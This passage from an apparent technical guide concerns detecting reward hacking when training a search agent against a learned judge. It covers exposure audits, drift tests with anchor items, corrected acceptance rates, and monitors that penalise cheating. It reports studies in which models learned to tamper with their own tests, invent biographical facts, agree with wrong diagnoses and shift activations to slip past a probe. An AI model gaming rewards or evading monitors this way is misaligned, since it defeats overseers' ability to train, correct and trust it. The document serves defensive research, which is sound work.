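Near misses have the highest exposure because they are so common. Training would still discourage them, since the judge accepts only 15% of them, compared with 27% of all results. To account for this, the last column shows a variant of exposure that Lyu and colleagues also tested, which multiplies a pattern's frequency by its expected advantage. The expected advantage is calculated with the formula given earlier, using the group's FPR and the overall acceptance rate. With this score, queries that repeat the question's wording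 become the main danger, followed by easy but useless questions.

In the mathematical experiments, the adjusted score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. It also helps explain why one pattern didn't spread even though exposure predicted it would. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the average response (26%). The adjustment probably matters more for search agents, because ordinary failed searches are far more common than the degenerate answers in those experiments.

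The developer should also run the audit separately on hard questions. If none of the attempts at a question finds relevant evidence, the judge in the example accepts 20% of the results instead of 27%. It accepts 25% of the results from repeated queries, so repeating a query then earns a positive advantage, although the audit of all questions showed a slightly negative one.

The groups should be narrow, because Lyu and colleagues found that the FPR of a particular answer could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. They also repeatedly resampled the data and recalculated the scores to test whether their predictions would hold in a different sample. For one pair of patterns, the expected ranking held in only 55% to 66% of the resamples, and they didn't train on that pair. A developer who finds two groups this close should treat both as likely to be exploited.

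Sampling can miss rare patterns. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 searches, it probably makes up less than 0.075% of them. Even if the judge always accepted it, its exposure would be a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to a takeover in the main mathematical runs, though a longer run would give it more time to grow. The audit also covers only the starting policy, and a better agent may write kinds of queries that the developer has never tested.

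## Detecting a failing judge during training

The judge can make new errors as the agent changes during training. Its average score isn't enough to detect them, because the score rises both when the agent finds more evidence and when it triggers more false positives. The table lists four signals to log every few dozen updates.

| Signal | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results the judge accepts | training log | includes false positives |
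| Answer accuracy | reference answers | doesn't show why an answer is wrong |
| Share of required evidence found | fixed set of annotated questions | may differ from the training questions |
| Share of results a second judge accepts | a judge of a different kind, outside the reward | may share the first judge's errors |

The annotated questions should stay the same throughout training and never be used as training data. Huang and colleagues set aside 1,200 questions, enough to estimate the average share of evidence found, give or take about three percentage points.

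### A rising score and flat accuracy

Suppose a training log contains these invented curves:

| Update | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results the judge accepts | 30% | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 52% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The judge's score and answer accuracy both rise at first, but after update 100 only the judge's score improves. The agent may have started to exploit the judge. It may also be finding better evidence that it can't interpret, in which case the judge's scores are correct. Or accuracy may have reached a ceiling, because the agent already finds nearly all the evidence and the remaining answers marked wrong are due to faulty reference answers or strict string matching. The judge's score can keep rising at a ceiling if the agent drops its useless searches.

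Two further measurements separate these cases: the share of required evidence that the agent finds on the annotated questions, and the accuracy of a stronger model that answers from the agent's search results.

| Change from update 100 to 300 | Exploitation | Weak reader | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence found | 50% → 42% | 50% → 70% | 92% → 93% |
| Stronger model's accuracy with the same results | 63% → 59% | 63% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

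If the agent is exploiting the judge, the evidence doesn't improve, so a stronger model answering from it doesn't become more accurate. If the agent is a weak reader, the stronger model's accuracy rises as the evidence improves, while the agent's stays flat. If accuracy has reached a ceiling, the evidence is almost complete and the stronger model does no better than the agent. The developer can confirm a ceiling by reading a few dozen of the answers marked wrong.

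The stronger model may answer some questions correctly without the search results, so the developer should also record its accuracy without them. A single training run can combine these cases, for example when an agent exploits the judge on hard questions and reaches a ceiling on easy ones, so it helps to plot the curves separately by difficulty.

### Choosing and reading a second judge

A second judge of the same kind is a weak check, because behaviour that misleads one language model often misleads others. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found this with monitors, which are models used to detect cheating so that training can penalise it. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where a response could interfere with its own tests. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy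 fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other language models that were not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses.

Arena-Hard, which gave the refusing Llama policy a misleading score, can also fail to show the damage from a planted flaw. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5 on the benchmark, while the model trained without the flaw scored 8.5.

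If the judge is a language model that compares search results with the agent's query, a better second check would be to look for recorded supporting passages among the results. If none are recorded, the developer could delete the search results and test whether the agent's answer changes, as Search-G1 does. Both checks make errors, but an agent that repeats the question's words in its query is unlikely to affect them the way it affects the judge.

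Two judges rarely accept the same share of results even before training, so the change in the gap between them is more informative than its size. If one accepts 30% and the other 25% at first, and they later accept 60% and 28%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 32.

Wang and colleagues used such a gap and a second signal to date the start of exploitation. The gap was the training reward minus the score without the planted bonus, and the second signal was how many of the highest-scoring responses contained the rewarded feature. They dated the start to the first step where both smoothed signals passed their thresholds. To test how much the date depended on the thresholds, they repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds. The dates fell within 46 steps of each other in five of the six runs, but spanned 142 steps in the run with the fixed format. For a search agent, the second signal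 could be the share of accepted searches that follow each query pattern from the exposure audit.

That signal requires a list of patterns, and the agent may develop one that isn't on it. To find unlisted patterns, Wong and colleagues had a language model compare saved responses with a control set and propose features that distinguished them. Another model recorded which of these features occurred in a larger sample, so the team could compare their frequency with the monitor's mistakes. For example, 5% of the cheating responses in unmonitored runs included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge as monitor. Most features correlated only very weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so the method is better for suggesting what to read than for proving what caused those mistakes.

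### Correcting the acceptance rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the logged acceptance rate gives an estimate of how many results are really relevant. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of searches that a judge accepts gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a judge accepts 60% of results, and it accepts 90% of relevant results and 20% of irrelevant ones, then the share of results that are actually relevant is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 57%. If the judge now accepts 50% of irrelevant results and the other rates are unchanged, the relevant share is only (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 25%.

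| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant results | 57% | 25% |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Results the judge accepts | 60% | 60% |

The logged curve would stay flat while more than half of the relevant results disappeared. Correcting it with the original false positive rate would still leave the estimate at 57%. Detecting the change requires labels for the agent's current results.

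If the judge accepts 12% of a large sample, the original error rates give an impossible estimate, that −11% of the results are relevant, so at least one of the rates must be out of date. But most changes in the error rates produce a plausible estimate, like the 57% above.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval for this correction. Let $a$ be the observed share among $n$ judged results and $p$ the corrected share. If the developer estimated the FPR from $m_0$ irrelevant results and the TPR from $m_1$ relevant ones, the variance of $p$ is approximately

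$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of judged results, the uncertain FPR and the uncertain TPR. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except where false positives and false negatives offset each other.

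Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 results and a person has labeled 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant ones. The estimate of 57% then has an interval from about 50% to 64%. With an FPR of 0.5, the estimate of 25% has an interval from about 5% to 43%. The second interval is much wider because the variance is divided by the square of Youden's $J$, which is only a third as large. Judging more results would hardly narrow either interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

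Fiedler (2026) also warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a low $J$ makes corrected estimates unstable. For comparisons between two models, he recommends reporting the difference in $J$ with its own interval. If that interval excludes zero, he recommends treating it as a strong warning against using the same error rates for both models. Checkpoints of a search agent can be compared in the same way.

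Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of labels between relevant and irrelevant results. When the judge's errors are rare, the interval is shortest at roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

When the judge above accepts 60% of results, the ratio of labels on irrelevant results to labels on relevant ones is 0.94, almost an even split. If only one result in ten is relevant, the judge accepts 27% and the ratio rises to 3.8, so about 160 of 200 labels should go to irrelevant results.

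The interval assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the labeled results as on the new ones. This assumption can fail while a search agent is training, because even a fixed judge's error rates can rise as the agent's results change. Lee and colleagues' justification, that the judge and its prompt don't change, is therefore not sufficient in this setting.

Fresh labels solve this problem, but they also make the correction less necessary. A person who labels 200 random results from the current policy can count the relevant ones directly. When 57% are relevant, this direct estimate has a margin of about 7 percentage points, the same as the corrected estimate. When 25% are relevant and the FPR is 0.5, the direct estimate has a margin of 6 points, compared with 19 for the corrected one. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a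 collection of human votes between pairs of responses, was accurate enough to beat using the labels directly. The main reason to correct the acceptance rate is to reuse error rates over many updates, which is safe only while those rates stay the same.

### A changed agent or a changed judge

The judge can also change during training, because a provider may replace a hosted model without notice or a colleague may edit the prompt. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) describes how to tell such a change from a change in the system that the judge evaluates. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

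It is hard to decide when a shift is large enough to count. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, but that chance grows if the developer repeats the test after every new score. When Li applied a standard test this way, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. In a simplified version, the judge originally accepted 20% of the irrelevant anchors. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and has the judge score randomly chosen irrelevant anchors. Each acceptance multiplies the stake by 1.8 and each rejection multiplies it by 0.8. If the judge is unchanged, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most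 5%, however often the developer checks, so reaching 20 is a valid alarm at the 5% level. The full method also detects a judge that has become stricter, handles several scoring criteria at once and adjusts bet sizes based on past results.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 scored responses, in which the judge changed after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five responses, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on general requests and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The typical delay was about 500 responses. With 50 anchors and a check for every twenty responses, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each set. The false-alarm rate was about 3%.

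The other change was a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores and made the system under evaluation look worse. A separate test checked for such a fall in quality. Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or within a set waiting period after it, and otherwise to the system. With a waiting period of 50 responses, the rule wrongly attributed the problem to the system in 29 of 120 runs on general requests. With a period of 300, it made this error in 10 runs on general requests and none on summaries. A longer waiting period delays the diagnosis but requires no extra labels.

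A developer who runs the judge from saved weights can check it more simply, by scoring the anchors again with the same software and settings. The scores should be nearly identical, so any substantial difference suggests that the prompt or configuration has changed.

Anchors can't reveal errors that new outputs cause, as Jiapeng Li, who compared the 35 coding agents, points out. The developer therefore needs both anchors and fresh labels to identify the cause:

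| Anchor scores | Error rates on current results | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | a real change in how well the agent searches |
| unchanged | higher | the agent now retrieves results that the judge gets wrong |
| changed | any | the judge, its prompt or its software has changed |

The betting test also works on fresh labels. A person labels random results from the current policy, and each irrelevant one multiplies the stake by the same factors, 1.8 if the judge accepted it and 0.8 if it didn't. If the FPR has risen to 0.5, the stake reaches 20 after about 17 irrelevant results on average. If 25% of results are relevant, finding 17 irrelevant ones means labeling about 23 results. Measuring the new FPR precisely takes far more labels, but a small number every few updates is enough to detect a rise this large.

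### Monitors that penalise cheating

Once the developer knows which behaviour exploits the judge, they can use a monitor to check every trajectory for it. But the monitor is also a learned judge, and its errors affect training too if its verdicts change the reward. Wong and colleagues tested monitors in three environments, with ten training runs for each set-up. The environments were the programming problems, medical questions where the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with the patient's wrong diagnosis, and short biographies where the reward gave too much weight to detail. In the biographies, the model learned to invent facts.

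They used two kinds of monitor. One was a language model that scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being trained. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating responses that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags. They aimed for an FPR of 5% and set the language model's cut-off separately for each environment, because its scores fell in different ranges in different environments.

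| Environment | Monitor | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| Programming | GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |
| Programming | Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
| Programming | Probe | 51% | 9.6% |
| Medical questions | Qwen3 235B | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biographies | Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25.4% |

The same model with nearly the same instructions was a reasonable monitor in one environment and almost useless in another. In the biographies, even the strictest cut-off had a false positive rate of 25%. Cut-offs also transferred poorly between datasets. The probe's cut-off gave a false positive rate of 5% on the unrelated examples of deception used to set it, but almost twice that on programming responses. A looser cut-off meant to give 10% gave 40%. For the same reason, a search agent's judge may need a separate cut-off for each tool or document collection.

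Penalising every flagged response did not prevent cheating in most of the programming runs. The likely reason is that successful cheating had at least as high an average reward as an honest attempt, even before the model learned to avoid flags. A response earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 if flagged. With a TPR of 0.67, successful cheating earned 3.5 − 0.67 × 3 = 1.49 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.035 × 3 = 1.45. With a TPR of 0.87, cheating would have earned only 0.89.

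A monitor's accuracy before training didn't predict how well it would work. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same error rates on saved responses, but models trained with GLM as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, which is further evidence that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

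The number of flags can also fall without the model improving. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the monitor flagged about 60% of responses at the start, even though the model never cheated. That share later fell almost to zero because the model's activations had shifted.

### What to do with a flagged attempt

A developer can set the judge's score for a flagged attempt to zero, drop the attempt from the update or give it a negative reward. Under GRPO, these choices also affect the other attempts in the group. Suppose four attempts each make one search. The judge accepts one useful result and one useless result from a known exploit, and rejects the other two.

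| Treatment of the exploit | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of the useful search | Advantage of each rejected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score set to 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Attempt dropped | no update | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Score set to −1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

The negative score discourages the exploit most, but it also does the most damage when the flag is wrong. Dropping the attempt is the mildest option, since a wrongly flagged search loses only its credit.

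Wong and colleagues compared penalties with dropping, which they call screening. Stronger and more frequent penalties prevented more cheating. But when the penalty rose with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of the runs collapsed into wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. Screening stopped the model from shifting its activations to avoid the probe, although some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

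Even when the researchers used true labels to drop every response that cheated successfully, the model still learned to cheat in 4 of 10 runs. The labels didn't cover failed attempts to interfere with the tests, or correct solutions that also interfered with them. Training continued to reinforce some of these responses, and the behavior became more common. In the same way, a search agent could retain the exploit of repeating the question's wording if the developer drops only the useless searches that do this and keeps rewarding the useful ones.

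The best results came from combining a looser cut-off, which flags more responses, with a more capable language model and easier training problems. In the medical environment, this reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the biographies, it reduced cheating by 86 points, but accuracy only partly recovered. Reference texts supported 32% of the claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% after training with a sound reward. With a probe instead of the language model, the reduction was only 9 points.

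### Responses to an alarm

The safest immediate response is to stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible start of the exploitation, since the exact start is uncertain. Restarting with the same judge would probably lead to the same problem, because the earlier policy still produces the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts.

The next step is to label a sample of current results and calculate error rates for each query pattern. If the anchors show that the judge has changed, restoring the old version or prompt may be enough. If one pattern accounts for most false positives, the developer can add labeled examples of it to the judge's training data, as Zhao and colleagues did with empty answers. If the errors are spread over many patterns, the judge needs a different design or a smaller role.

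Masking a pattern (blocking its reward with a rule) is quicker than retraining the judge, but the agent may soon move to another flaw, as the policies did when Lyu and colleagues masked a pattern. Before resuming training, the developer should repeat the exposure audit without the masked pattern and deal with the other high-scoring patterns. A rule that is too broad also blocks useful searches, because the question's own wording is sometimes the best query.

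Reducing the judge's role limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found. Giving its scores a smaller weight isn't enough with ordinary GRPO, because the weight has no effect in tied groups. The developer can use the scores only for attempts with a right answer, or switch them off when every attempt in a group fails. Easier questions also reduce the judge's influence, because fewer groups end in a tie. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs without a monitor, all the models trained on the hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those trained on the easy ones.

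When the judge is turned off, failed groups lose training signal, and annotated questions can replace part of it. The developer would have to keep these questions separate from the hidden set, because that set can't serve as an independent check once the agent has trained on it.
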